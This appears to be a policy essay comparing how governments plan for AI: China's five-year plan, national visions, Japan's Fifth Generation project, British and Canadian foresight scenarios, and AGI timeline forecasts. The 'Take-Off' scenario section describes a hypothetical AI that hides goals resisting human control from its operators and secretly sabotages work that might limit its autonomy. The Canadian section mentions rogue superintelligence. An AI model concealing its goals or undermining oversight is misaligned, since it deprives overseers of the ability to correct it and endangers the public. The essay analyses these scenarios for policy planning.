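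Even so, the clause attracted attention abroad. The plan is the first consequential national policy document in China to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), and American policymakers want to know whether China is racing to build it. The plan is weak evidence of a race. The sentence after the AGI clause calls for developing general-purpose and specialised industrial models side by side, and the section on computing calls only for studying the case for very large computing clusters. Chinese planners seem to be keeping several options open while spending most of their effort on applications. They could still be pursuing AGI through companies or programmes that a public document would not describe.

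The plan covers procedures for managing risk in more detail than the dangers themselves. It calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, including safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It would also improve algorithm registration, transparency rules and security assessments. The only specific abuses listed in this passage are data misuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information. People at the same annual meetings raised much larger dangers. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control, according to aisafetychina.

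The plan covers jobs in more detail. It calls for a survey mechanism to track AI's effect on employment, retraining for people who have to change jobs, and better ways to prevent large-scale unemployment. It also relies on AI to create jobs, and calls for using robots in dangerous work and understaffed occupations. These measures suit a transition in which most displaced workers can find other work.

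### National visions for 2045 to 2071

Plans with longer horizons contain less about AI. Indonesia's plan for 2025 to 2045 treats new technology, including AI, as one of several global trends to which the country must adapt, and none of its five headline targets concerns AI. A separate national AI strategy, published in 2020 and also running to 2045, lists health, government reform, education and research, food security, and transport and cities as the areas in which to use AI. Indonesia's planners therefore treat AI mainly as a tool for reaching goals they would have had anyway.

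The United Arab Emirates gives AI a larger role. Its Centennial 2071 vision, launched in 2017, aims to make the country the best in the world by its hundredth anniversary through better education, government, social cohesion and a more diverse economy. Later that year the government presented an AI strategy as the first big project under the vision and appointed a minister for AI. The strategy treats AI as a tool for public services and as an industry that can help replace oil. Its targets run only to 2031.

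The African Union adopted Agenda 2063 in 2015, when few governments were thinking about AI. The short version written for the public promises a continental high-speed rail network and an online university but doesn't mention AI. In July 2024 African ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy, which presents AI as a way to achieve the agenda's existing aims.

All three put AI in a separate strategy and left their long-term goals unchanged. This is a sensible way to add a new tool, and it spares governments from renegotiating goals that took years to agree on. It works less well if AI changes whether those goals make sense. Indonesia's income target, for instance, depends on finding productive work for a large young population, and a separate AI strategy gives planners no reason to revisit that target.

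### The case for setting targets

Planners who set targets can argue that forecasters ask the wrong question, because how much AI a country will have in 2035 depends partly on what its government does now. China's plan calls for research and development spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, which would make it at least 40 per cent higher in 2030 than in 2025. It also calls for universities to open AI and chip courses unusually quickly. Students who start a four-year degree in 2027 graduate in 2031, so a government that waits for clear evidence about AI may have too few engineers to act on it.

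Targets can also solve a coordination problem. A power company may not build new lines until it knows that data centres are coming, and developers may not build data centres until they know there will be power. Both would profit from building at the same time. A public target backed by funding gives each a reason to expect the other to invest. China's planners explicitly address this problem when they call for renewable electricity and computing facilities to be located together.

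The argument is strongest for capacity that is useful however fast AI improves. Economists use "regret" to mean how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Regret is low for a reliable grid, good public data or officials who can test an AI system, because a country would want these even if AI progress stopped. It could be much higher for a large stock of specialised chips, which lose their value quickly if demand is lower than expected or better chips come along. The National People's Congress text itself warns against building too far ahead of need and against inefficient public investment, a warning that matters when every region has an AI target to meet.

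China's record is encouraging but hard to interpret. In March 2026 Premier Li Qiang said that Chinese models led the world's open-source ecosystem, and the best openly released models are Chinese. That roughly fits the 2017 target of leading in some technologies by 2025. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers mostly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States. But Chinese companies might have got this far without the plan, since they had skilled engineers, a huge market and American research to learn from. The planners also didn't foresee how the companies would succeed, since the five technical fields they singled out for progress by 2020 didn't include large language models, on which the later successes depend.

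### Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project

Japan had tried something similar, on a smaller scale, 35 years before China's first AI plan. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge, translate between languages and understand speech. The ministry's planners also chose the method, logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The planners wanted machines with many processors working in parallel, able to make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences (single steps of reasoning) a second.

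A new research institute, ICOT, ran the project in three stages with researchers on loan from Japan's large electronics firms. By 1992 the government had spent more than 50 billion yen, or about 400 million dollars at the time. ICOT had built several working parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with a programming language and an operating system for them. But it had not produced computers that could converse or translate as the founders had hoped, and hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines. Ordinary workstations had improved so much that they could run similar software more cheaply. The ministry eventually offered ICOT's software free to anyone.

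The project coordinated its participants fairly well. Rival companies pooled their staff for a decade and built complicated machines, and many young researchers learned to program parallel computers. But the ministry chose the wrong target. It committed to logic programming in 1982, which made it hard to benefit when progress came from elsewhere, first from cheap standard processors and much later from neural networks, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

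Britain started its Alvey programme of computer research and American companies formed a research consortium, both largely in response to Japan's project. A country that sets a national target can therefore speed up a technology's development abroad without gaining a lead itself.

One project can't show that AI targets fail in general, and China's differ from Japan's in two ways. Most of China's recent targets concern the spread of existing technology, which is easier to plan than invention. Chinese planners have also avoided committing to one method, and the "AI Plus" policy supports several technical paths. The Japanese case is a better warning about the AGI clause than about these targets, and it suggests the planners were wise to leave that clause vague.

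### What a target leaves open

The main objection to this view is that a government can set a target for AI without deciding what to do if AI arrives early, arrives abroad or undermines the plan's other targets.

If AGI arrived in 2028, China's planners would be halfway to a target of 90 per cent AI adoption that no longer mattered. Their targets measure how widely people use AI and don't cover how a ministry should respond to a jump in what AI can do. If AGI arrived first in the United States, the plan's drive for self-reliance in chips and software would be a partial answer, because it is meant to protect China from being cut off. Smaller countries have less protection. Indonesia could meet every goal in its AI strategy and still lose export jobs because factories in richer countries had automated.

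The five-year plan's AI target can conflict with its other targets. It aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent and expects output per worker to grow faster than GDP, which is only possible if the number of workers falls. In 2025 GDP grew by 5 per cent and output per worker by 6.1 per cent, which implies about 1 per cent fewer workers, a decline that an ageing country can absorb through retirement. If, for illustration, AI raised growth in output per worker to 10 per cent while GDP grew by 6 per cent, employment would fall by 1 − 1.06/1.10, or about 3.6 per cent, in a single year. If retirement still accounted for 1 point of that, unemployment would rise by roughly 2.6 points and pass the ceiling unless it had started below 3 per cent.

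Under the plan, household income is also expected to keep pace with GDP, and pay to rise in line with productivity. Neither would happen if income shifted from workers to the owners of AI, as in the case British forecasters tested, even if growth were excellent. Officials would have to choose between spreading AI quickly and protecting jobs and wages. The plan favours protection, since it makes full employment a priority and requests assessments of how major policies affect jobs. But its employment chapter sets no threshold at which the government would slow the spread of AI or begin paying people in some other way.

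Planners can reasonably reply that a five-year plan covers everything from grain to football, and that a detailed response to one kind of AI could be out of date before officials finished negotiating it. aisafetychina defends the preference for general mechanisms over specific risks on these grounds. China can also act between plans, as it did with "AI Plus", and the amendment procedure allows larger changes. Some of the missing detail may come from elsewhere. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, has proposed an emergency system for AI that would span several departments and include regular drills.

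Those mechanisms may not receive as much support as the growth targets. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) finds that national AI strategies tend to back economic goals with funding more reliably than they back ethical goals with rules. The finding is tentative, because the paper describes its sample only as "15-20" strategies. It does fit a system in which a mayor can easily count factories but has no similar number for risks avoided.

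General mechanisms also work only if someone has decided what actions should follow from them. China's planners could make that decision without giving up their targets or predicting when AGI will arrive. They have already promised a survey of AI's effect on jobs, and they could attach a trigger to it, a threshold fixed in advance at which the plan changes course. For example, wider unemployment benefits could begin automatically if AI displaced more than a stated number of workers in a quarter.

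## The third view: AI as a set of scenarios without probabilities

Foresight units ask what a government would do if AI developed very differently from what its plan assumes, a question that national targets leave open. They explore it through scenarios, some of them extreme, and usually decline to say how likely each one is. Britain's Government Office for Science has done this twice for AI and has explained its method step by step.

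### How a foresight unit builds scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as quick work for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Officials consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

They began by listing 27 factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can predict with confidence. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

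For each uncertainty they then wrote down two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome is AI that improves gradually and only answers requests under human oversight. The high outcome is "initial AGI", which acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. The office admitted that two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistically simple, but the simplification made the possible futures easy to count. Five uncertainties give 2^5, or 32, combinations.

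Thirty-two futures were too many for a workshop, so the officials tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed incoherent or especially implausible, which left 13. Experts voted on these to choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful. The officials then wrote a full story for each, adding the detail that the two-ended scales had left out. The five ranged from "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slower than investors hoped, to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which one system may have become so general that nobody can test it for every use.

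### Ruling out combinations

The technique for shortening the list is called general morphological analysis. The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it for problems with many parts that can't be quantified. Ritchey explains in *General Morphological Analysis* that analysts list the dimensions of a problem, give each one a range of possible values, and then compare the values in pairs. They discard every combination that contains two values that can't both hold.

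Ritchey's example is a study by Sweden's defence research agency of what to do with the country's bomb shelters after the Cold War. A simplified version had six issues and 2,304 possible policies. One option was to give everybody a shelter of the same quality, and others gave priority to particular areas. A policy cannot do both, so the analysts could discard every policy that combined the two, regardless of how it handled the other four issues.

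The same method works for AI. Suppose planners ask only three questions about 2030: whether AI is much more capable than today, whether many organisations use it, and whether it has displaced many workers. Each question has two answers, so there are eight combinations. AI can't displace many workers if hardly any organisation uses it, so "little use" and "many jobs lost" are an inconsistent pair. Two of the eight combinations contain that pair, one with much more capable AI and one without, and the planners can drop both.

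With five two-answer questions, one inconsistent pair of answers removes 2^3, or 8, of the 32 combinations, because the other three questions can still have any answer. The British officials dropped 19 combinations, so they must have rejected at least three pairs if they worked only by pairs. The method saves hardly any work at this size, since there are 40 pairs to check and only 32 combinations. It saves much more on larger problems. Ritchey notes that a few hundred checks can deal with 100,000 combinations, and a later overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey 2022), puts the usual reduction in combinations at 90 or even 99 per cent.

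Analysts can reject a pair because it is a contradiction in terms, as the shelter policy was, because it is very implausible on the evidence, or because it is ethically or politically unacceptable. Ritchey wants analysts to leave judgements about what is acceptable out of the first round, so that they find out what is possible before deciding what they want.

In AI scenarios, most rejected pairs are probably rejected because they seem implausible, and that judgement depends heavily on what the analysts already believe. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, uses the same technique, starting from nine yes-or-no questions that give 512 combinations. The centre has published its reasons for dropping some of them. It rejected futures in which the United States and China were in an all-out AI race but AI could not yet greatly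 speed up AI research, because it thought governments would not give AI such priority without those gains. That judgement affects 128 of the 512 combinations, and it is debatable, because a government might join a race expecting automated research to arrive later. The team also left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible but less relevant to policy.

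### From "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off"

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote the evidence and the scenario stories but kept the uncertainties broadly the same. In response to reviewers' comments, it split how widely people use AI and how AI affects jobs into separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, which allows 15,625 combinations, and it chose five of these as its scenarios.

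| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best systems. A high score for security means that AI does what its operators intend and that misuse is rarer and less severe.

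The five scenarios follow three paths for AI capability. On the slow path, progress slows after 2028, and in 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Even then, it is clearly more capable than in mid-2026 and writes nearly all code. On the middle path, current trends continue until AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote employee does. On the fast path, it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks, so three of the five scenarios contain AGI. The office still advises policymakers not to fixate on that threshold, because AI could transform society well before reaching it.

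Two scenarios can assume equally capable AI and still have very different economic outcomes. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, the AI sector creates many new jobs, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate most remote work from 2029, and only half of the people they replace find another job. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and weak consumer demand cancels nearly all the growth expected from AI. Most of the profits go abroad, and wage tax revenue falls as welfare costs rise.

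Take-Off assumes much more abrupt change, in which AI takes over much of AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. From 2029, the best systems outperform human experts in almost every field. They learn continuously, rarely make errors and produce decades' worth of scientific progress in a few years. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls them. Britain and its closest intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more.

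The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, yet unemployment is higher than in a recession, because employers can buy artificial remote workers for much less than a salary. As in Transformation Economy, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Jobs that need skilled hands or a physical presence hold up better, though robots have begun to take some of them. Managers still sign off on the big decisions, but mostly approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

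The leading system has also accidentally acquired goals during training that lead it to resist human control. It conceals these goals from its operators, and nobody can check its reasoning. Officials dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing an arms race with China. By 2030 the system controls critical infrastructure and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. The scenario contains no open catastrophe before then, but the most extreme possibility in the office's outlook to 2040 is a threat to humanity's existence.

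In the table of scores, the only scenario with the highest capability also has the lowest security and cooperation, so the set has no scenario in which people manage to control a take-off. The 2023 edition did have something like it, since Knife's Edge combined a capability score of 5 with a safety score of 4. The new edition also generally assumes that more capable AI spreads more widely, although it acknowledges that restricted access, laws or habits could prevent this.

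The office also deliberately omits likelihoods, which it considers beyond the report's scope, and any response from the British government. Officials are meant to add their own policy to each scenario and see what changes. This makes the scenarios resemble a fiscal projection on unchanged policy, and they are equally artificial. The office conceded in 2023 that it was implausible for a government to do nothing until 2030. Leaving out the government's response also makes the scenarios look darker. The first edition had no largely benign scenario, and the office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. All five scenarios end in 2030, with a few paragraphs each on the following decade.

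### What other governments have imagined

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, published *Foresight on AI* in February 2026. The report looks further ahead than the British scenarios but assumes less capable AI. Its four short scenarios include cartoons and invented documents, several of them dated 2035. In one scenario, AI is everywhere and privacy has mostly gone. In another, people rely on AI companions for friendship, advice and love. In the third, institutions use unreliable AI that nobody can hold to account, and the fourth is about work.

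None of the four scenarios includes AGI or a sudden jump in capability. Most jobs are not entirely automated, some companies have to rehire people they laid off, and employees stay up late correcting AI's mistakes. The nearest thing to a discontinuity is a faulty software update that shuts down more than a million robots around the world. The unit points out that AI whose work a person must review is only as fast as the reviewer. The scenarios could describe 2035 well if AI develops gradually, but they would badly mislead planners if AI no longer needed human review.

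The Canadian scenarios are better than the British ones at showing what AI might do to daily life. They include a school dashboard that shows a parent that her 11-year-old fidgets 32.7 per cent more than his classmates, and landlords' software that keeps rejecting a tenant, apparently because her brother comes over at night to look after her son. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the uncertainties in its British scenarios don't focus explicitly on such effects and suggests that departments add them.

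A year earlier, people from the same government had discussed far more extreme futures. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes how the organisers combined five paths for capability, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition between developers, which gave 30 combinations. They chose five, favouring extreme ones because governments usually neglect them.

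Three of the five scenarios involve artificial superintelligence by 2030, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. In "Hypercompetition", two or more rivals, such as the United States and China, each control a superintelligence. Machines could do all human work and give everyone a high income, but a miscalculation between the rivals could start a catastrophic war. In "Hyperpower", one owner controls a single superintelligence and could impose a global tyranny. In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the AI, and humanity may not survive. The other two scenarios are milder, but even in "AI Stall", where AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026, automation moves significantly faster than it did between 1990 and 2020.

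Cass-Beggs and da Mota state the assumptions behind this choice. They think human control of superintelligence is highly unlikely on a short timetable, but they include that scenario because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. They leave out AGI as a lasting state because they expect it to turn into superintelligence almost at once. If that expectation is wrong, their set lacks the scenario a finance ministry would most want to examine, in which AI does human-level work on a huge scale for a decade or two without becoming incomprehensible.

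Spain has looked further ahead and set AGI aside. *HispanIA 2040* (2025), from the government's foresight office, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, is subtitled "how artificial intelligence will improve our future". Its prologue opens by claiming that "something" will not become "someone", at least not in the coming decades, and adds that AGI does not yet exist. According to the project's web page, *El propósito*, the project covers five national challenges and proposes 12 lines of policy. The office gave priority to uses of AI supported by empirical evidence and estimated their effect from Spain's starting point.

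The method yields firmer numbers than a story about 2040 could, but it leaves little room for a discontinuity because researchers can only collect evidence on AI that exists. The opening claim also conflates AI becoming a "someone" with AI transforming the economy. AI could do most office work, or speed up science enough to transform an economy, without becoming a "someone". The prologue makes a prediction covering decades, so *HispanIA 2040* is closer to a single forecast than to the British or Canadian scenarios, even though a foresight unit wrote it.

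### Why leave out the odds?

Scenarios let officials discuss an extreme outcome without endorsing it. Take-Off, a scenario in a British government document with a foreword by the government's chief scientific adviser, describes an AI that deceives its makers and runs critical systems. If the document had put the chance of this at 10 per cent, journalists would have asked ministers what they were doing about it, and the Treasury would have asked where the number came from. Officials would probably have cut the scenario or made it milder.

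Leaving out probabilities also lets people with very different expectations work on the same document. Departments including the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office took part in the British workshops, and the outside advisers included Shane Legg of the AI company Google DeepMind, the Oxford computer scientist Mike Wooldridge and the economist Diane Coyle. Such a group is unlikely to agree on the probability of a take-off by 2030, but its members could still help make the scenario coherent. An education official can use it to ask what happens to graduates if companies stop hiring beginners.

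Such questions reveal assumptions that planners don't know they are making. Planners who expand universities assume that employers will want more graduates. Those who regulate AI through safety tests assume that somebody can test a general system in all its uses, and the British office cites this as a policy that people expect to work but that might fail. It also asks departments to consider trends that might fail, such as large technology companies' ability to catch up with whoever takes the lead. Morphological analysis similarly makes scenario writers examine their own terms. Ritchey observes that vague terms become embarrassingly obvious once a group has to decide whether two of them are compatible.

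A more technical argument against probabilities is that the British scenarios assume the government does nothing, which nobody expects. Any odds would describe a world that will not exist, and good policy ought to change them. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it for a related reason. It wanted policymakers to think about the decisions that lead to each future rather than which future is most likely.

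### The dispute over attaching probabilities

One objection is that a government can't decide how much to spend preparing for a scenario without some idea of how likely it is. Suppose a retraining system costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion if AI displaced workers on the scale of Take-Off, but nothing otherwise. It is worth building if the chance of that displacement is above 10 per cent. One official may privately think the chance is 2 per cent and another 30 per cent. They can agree that the scenario is plausible but disagree about whether to fund the system, without finding out that their estimates differ.

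Defenders of scenarios can answer that the calculation doesn't need an exact probability. Officials only have to judge whether the chance is above or below 10 per cent, and experts whose estimates differ widely may still agree on that. Other measures are worthwhile in every scenario. The 2023 edition of the British scenarios named three such areas: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it well, and working with other countries. But the hard choices are about expensive measures that help in only one or two scenarios, and those require at least a rough estimate of probability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota come close to making one when they argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan.

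Foresight units also make judgements of probability without saying so. When the British officials discarded 19 of their 32 combinations, they were in effect giving most of them a probability close to zero. The 2026 edition states that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI until 2030. This makes Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at that level, one of the less likely scenarios, but the table of scores doesn't show this. The Department of Health and Social Care went further when it adapted the scenarios for its own use. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and dropped both of the slow scenarios, a judgement about likelihood that may well have been right.

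Readers given no probabilities may simply plan for the middle scenario, a familiar worry among scenario writers. Augmented Growth is third of the five, has a middling score for capability, and is by far the most pleasant to plan for, but it is not obviously the most likely. At the seven-month doubling time that the British office cites from METR, AI would go from 12-hour tasks in February 2026 to month-long tasks by the middle of 2028 and tasks of nearly two working years by the end of 2030. The office describes the middle scenario as AI that can do tasks of "a month or longer", so a reader who pictures month-long tasks may underestimate what the AI could do. The office stresses that it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark, but the middle scenario may still differ from what would happen if the trend continued.

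Giving each scenario equal weight would be no better, because the writers choose how many scenarios to put on each path. A reader who weighted the British scenarios equally would put the chance of a take-off by 2030 at 20 per cent, while a reader who did the same with the Canadian workshop's scenarios would put the chance of superintelligence by that year at 60 per cent.

Equal attention can also keep planners working on a scenario after it stops being plausible. In 2023, the low end of the British capability scale was AI that only responded to requests. By June 2026, the office was describing existing systems as highly autonomous, and its new lowest score meant AI substantially more capable than those systems. A department that had prepared equally for all five original scenarios would have spent part of its effort on a future that had become implausible in under three years.

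Still, critics would be wrong to demand a probability for each scenario. A scenario combines dozens of details, and each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely to come true as written. If the six uncertainties were independent and each had an even chance of turning out as a scenario describes, all six would do so with a probability of 1 in 64. The office also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent.

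The three capability paths are much better candidates for probabilities than the stories are. Each describes roughly what AI can do in 2030, and the world can't be on more than one of them then. The office could ask its experts how likely each path is and publish the full range of answers instead of an average. If estimates for the fast path ran from 2 to 50 per cent, readers would learn that the experts disagree and that many of them don't consider that path negligible. The office could do this without changing the stories.

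The Centre for Future Generations offers a more modest compromise. It includes numerical estimates in its scenarios but doesn't assign probabilities to them. The computing power behind the largest AI training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year if progress reaches a plateau and 3.5 a year in a take-off. The centre cautions that the comparison between scenarios matters more than any one figure, but readers can still compare the figures with events to see which scenario the world is starting to resemble.

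### Using a 2030 scenario in a 2060 plan

The British scenarios end almost exactly when the country's long-term fiscal projections begin, in 2030-31. A planner preparing for pensions in 2060 has five scenarios for the years before the projections begin, but only a few paragraphs about the years the projections cover.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. That is roughly twice the growth that the fiscal baseline implies for the same decade and well above the watchdog's optimistic scenario. In the Take-Off scenario, growth could reach "unprecedented levels", with nearly all of the gains going to the owners of computing power, energy and capital unless governments intervene. One part of the British government therefore considers faster growth plausible than the watchdog includes in its range.

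Foresight units can reply that the exact date matters less than it seems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that replacing 2030 with 2027 or 2035 would leave the possible levels of AI the same and change only their likelihood. A pensions planner can therefore use the Take-Off scenario, start it in 2029 or 2045, and work out the effect on the pension system in each case. The British office also warns that progress in Slow Burn may speed up after 2030 if researchers find a new kind of model, and that institutions that had relaxed might be unprepared. This is a good reply, but it makes the missing probabilities matter more. The chance that AI is still on the slow path must be lower in 2060 than in 2030, and scenarios without probabilities don't help planners judge how much lower.

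Governments can also write scenarios that cover the same period as their plans. Britain's health department extended each of its three AI scenarios further into the future to see how the health and care system would cope. The Finnish Government's Report on the Future sets out four scenarios for 2045 and the paths that lead to them. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future, instead lists 100 radical technologies that may arrive by 2045 and examines what they could mean for society. A list is easier to extend over 20 years than a story, because forecasters can consider one technology at a time. Its weakness is that AI that speeds up research in general could bring many of the 100 technologies forward at once.

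Transformation Economy describes falling revenue from wage taxes and rising welfare spending but does not quantify either, and a fiscal office would need figures as well as a longer scenario. The Government Office for Science reports that other parts of the British government are already modelling how automation affects productivity and growth.

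## The fourth view: transformative AI as the case to plan for

A fourth group thinks governments should plan first for transformative AI. Foresight units, by contrast, present an AI take-off alongside several milder scenarios and let officials decide how much attention each deserves. A ministry that followed the fourth group's advice would base its plan for 2045 on an economy in which machines do most cognitive work, and treat slower progress as the alternative scenario. Few people hold this view in full, but large parts of it appear in a US defence law and in the work of several research groups.

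### The argument in steps

1. There is a substantial chance that transformative AI will arrive before the plan ends.
2. If it arrives, it will affect the country more than almost anything else in the plan.
3. Governments need years to prepare, so they can't wait until it is here.
4. Planners should therefore make it their main case.

The claim about effects follows almost directly from the definition of transformative AI. The argument depends more on its claims about the odds and lead times, and on an unstated assumption that officials know what preparing would involve.

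The evidence on lead times is fairly good. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administration. A government that waited for mass job displacement would have none of them ready. Long lead times can also weaken the argument. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some heads of AI companies expect, most of this preparation would come too late. The RAND team takes that as a reason to hurry, but it also means the argument is strongest if AGI is neither imminent nor very distant.

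The last step depends on what "main case" means. A fiscal forecaster's central case is usually the path that looks most likely under current policy. Defence planners prepare for events that they consider unlikely but that would be very damaging, and Sarma and colleagues give a crisis over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001 as examples. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues want agencies to make contingency plans for AGI, without endorsing a particular forecast. The fourth view is much easier to defend if "main case" means an event damaging enough to prepare for than if it means the most likely path.

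Transformative AI is hard to ignore when its odds and effects are considered together. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that by 2045 AI will have made an economy 2.2 times its baseline size, as ten years of 10 per cent growth would, and a 70 per cent chance that the economy will be at its baseline size. The expected size is 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.36 times the baseline. That gain is about twice the one in the British fiscal watchdog's best scenario. But planners should not plan for an economy 36 per cent larger, because neither outcome would produce one. They have to choose one of the two outcomes or find measures that suit both.

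### When forecasters expect AGI

Sarma and colleagues compared surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites and models based on computing power. Expected dates have moved closer under all three methods. The table adds newer figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting political events, and Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts.

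| Forecasters | When asked | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | 2020 | AGI, by the site's criteria | about 2070 |
| Metaculus users | early 2026 | AGI, by the site's criteria | about 2033 |
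| AI experts | spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |

The 2023 survey gives reason not to take any of these years literally. Machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the survey's median dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart.

The 2026 panel used a more precise definition. AGI had to be a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If it happened, the experts put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying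 gives rough overall odds:

- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

On these figures, AGI has about a 30 per cent chance of arriving before Indonesia's plan ends in 2045, and a more than 60 per cent chance of arriving before the British fiscal projections end in 2075-76. The argument for making AGI the central case is therefore strongest for fiscal watchdogs, whose baselines currently include very little AI. But an AGI that arrived in 2065 would have only ten years to affect the public finances, so the chance of a large effect within the projection is lower than 60 per cent.

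The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 24 per cent chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11 per cent chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, a total of 35 per cent for something like Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The superforecasters' total was just under a third. Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer, but they still thought the most likely level was a change on the scale of electricity.

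Negele and colleagues looked for anything that would stop AI progress before AGI, and found no bottleneck that made near-term AGI implausible. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fivefold a year. Better methods also halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which is equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase a year. Together these give about 14-fold growth a year, close to the 15-fold they cite. They thought electricity and money might slow this growth, since AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's entire generating capacity. A shortage of new training text looked less serious than it once had, because models can now learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check.

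The RAND review rates the shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, and specific years and economic forecasts as weak ones. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which compares five groups of forecasters, concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion but that no group seems especially reliable. Planners therefore have reason to take AGI seriously, but too little evidence to put a date in a plan.

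### How recent forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but some forecasts of smaller steps can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

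The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with million-dollar rewards, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

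Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

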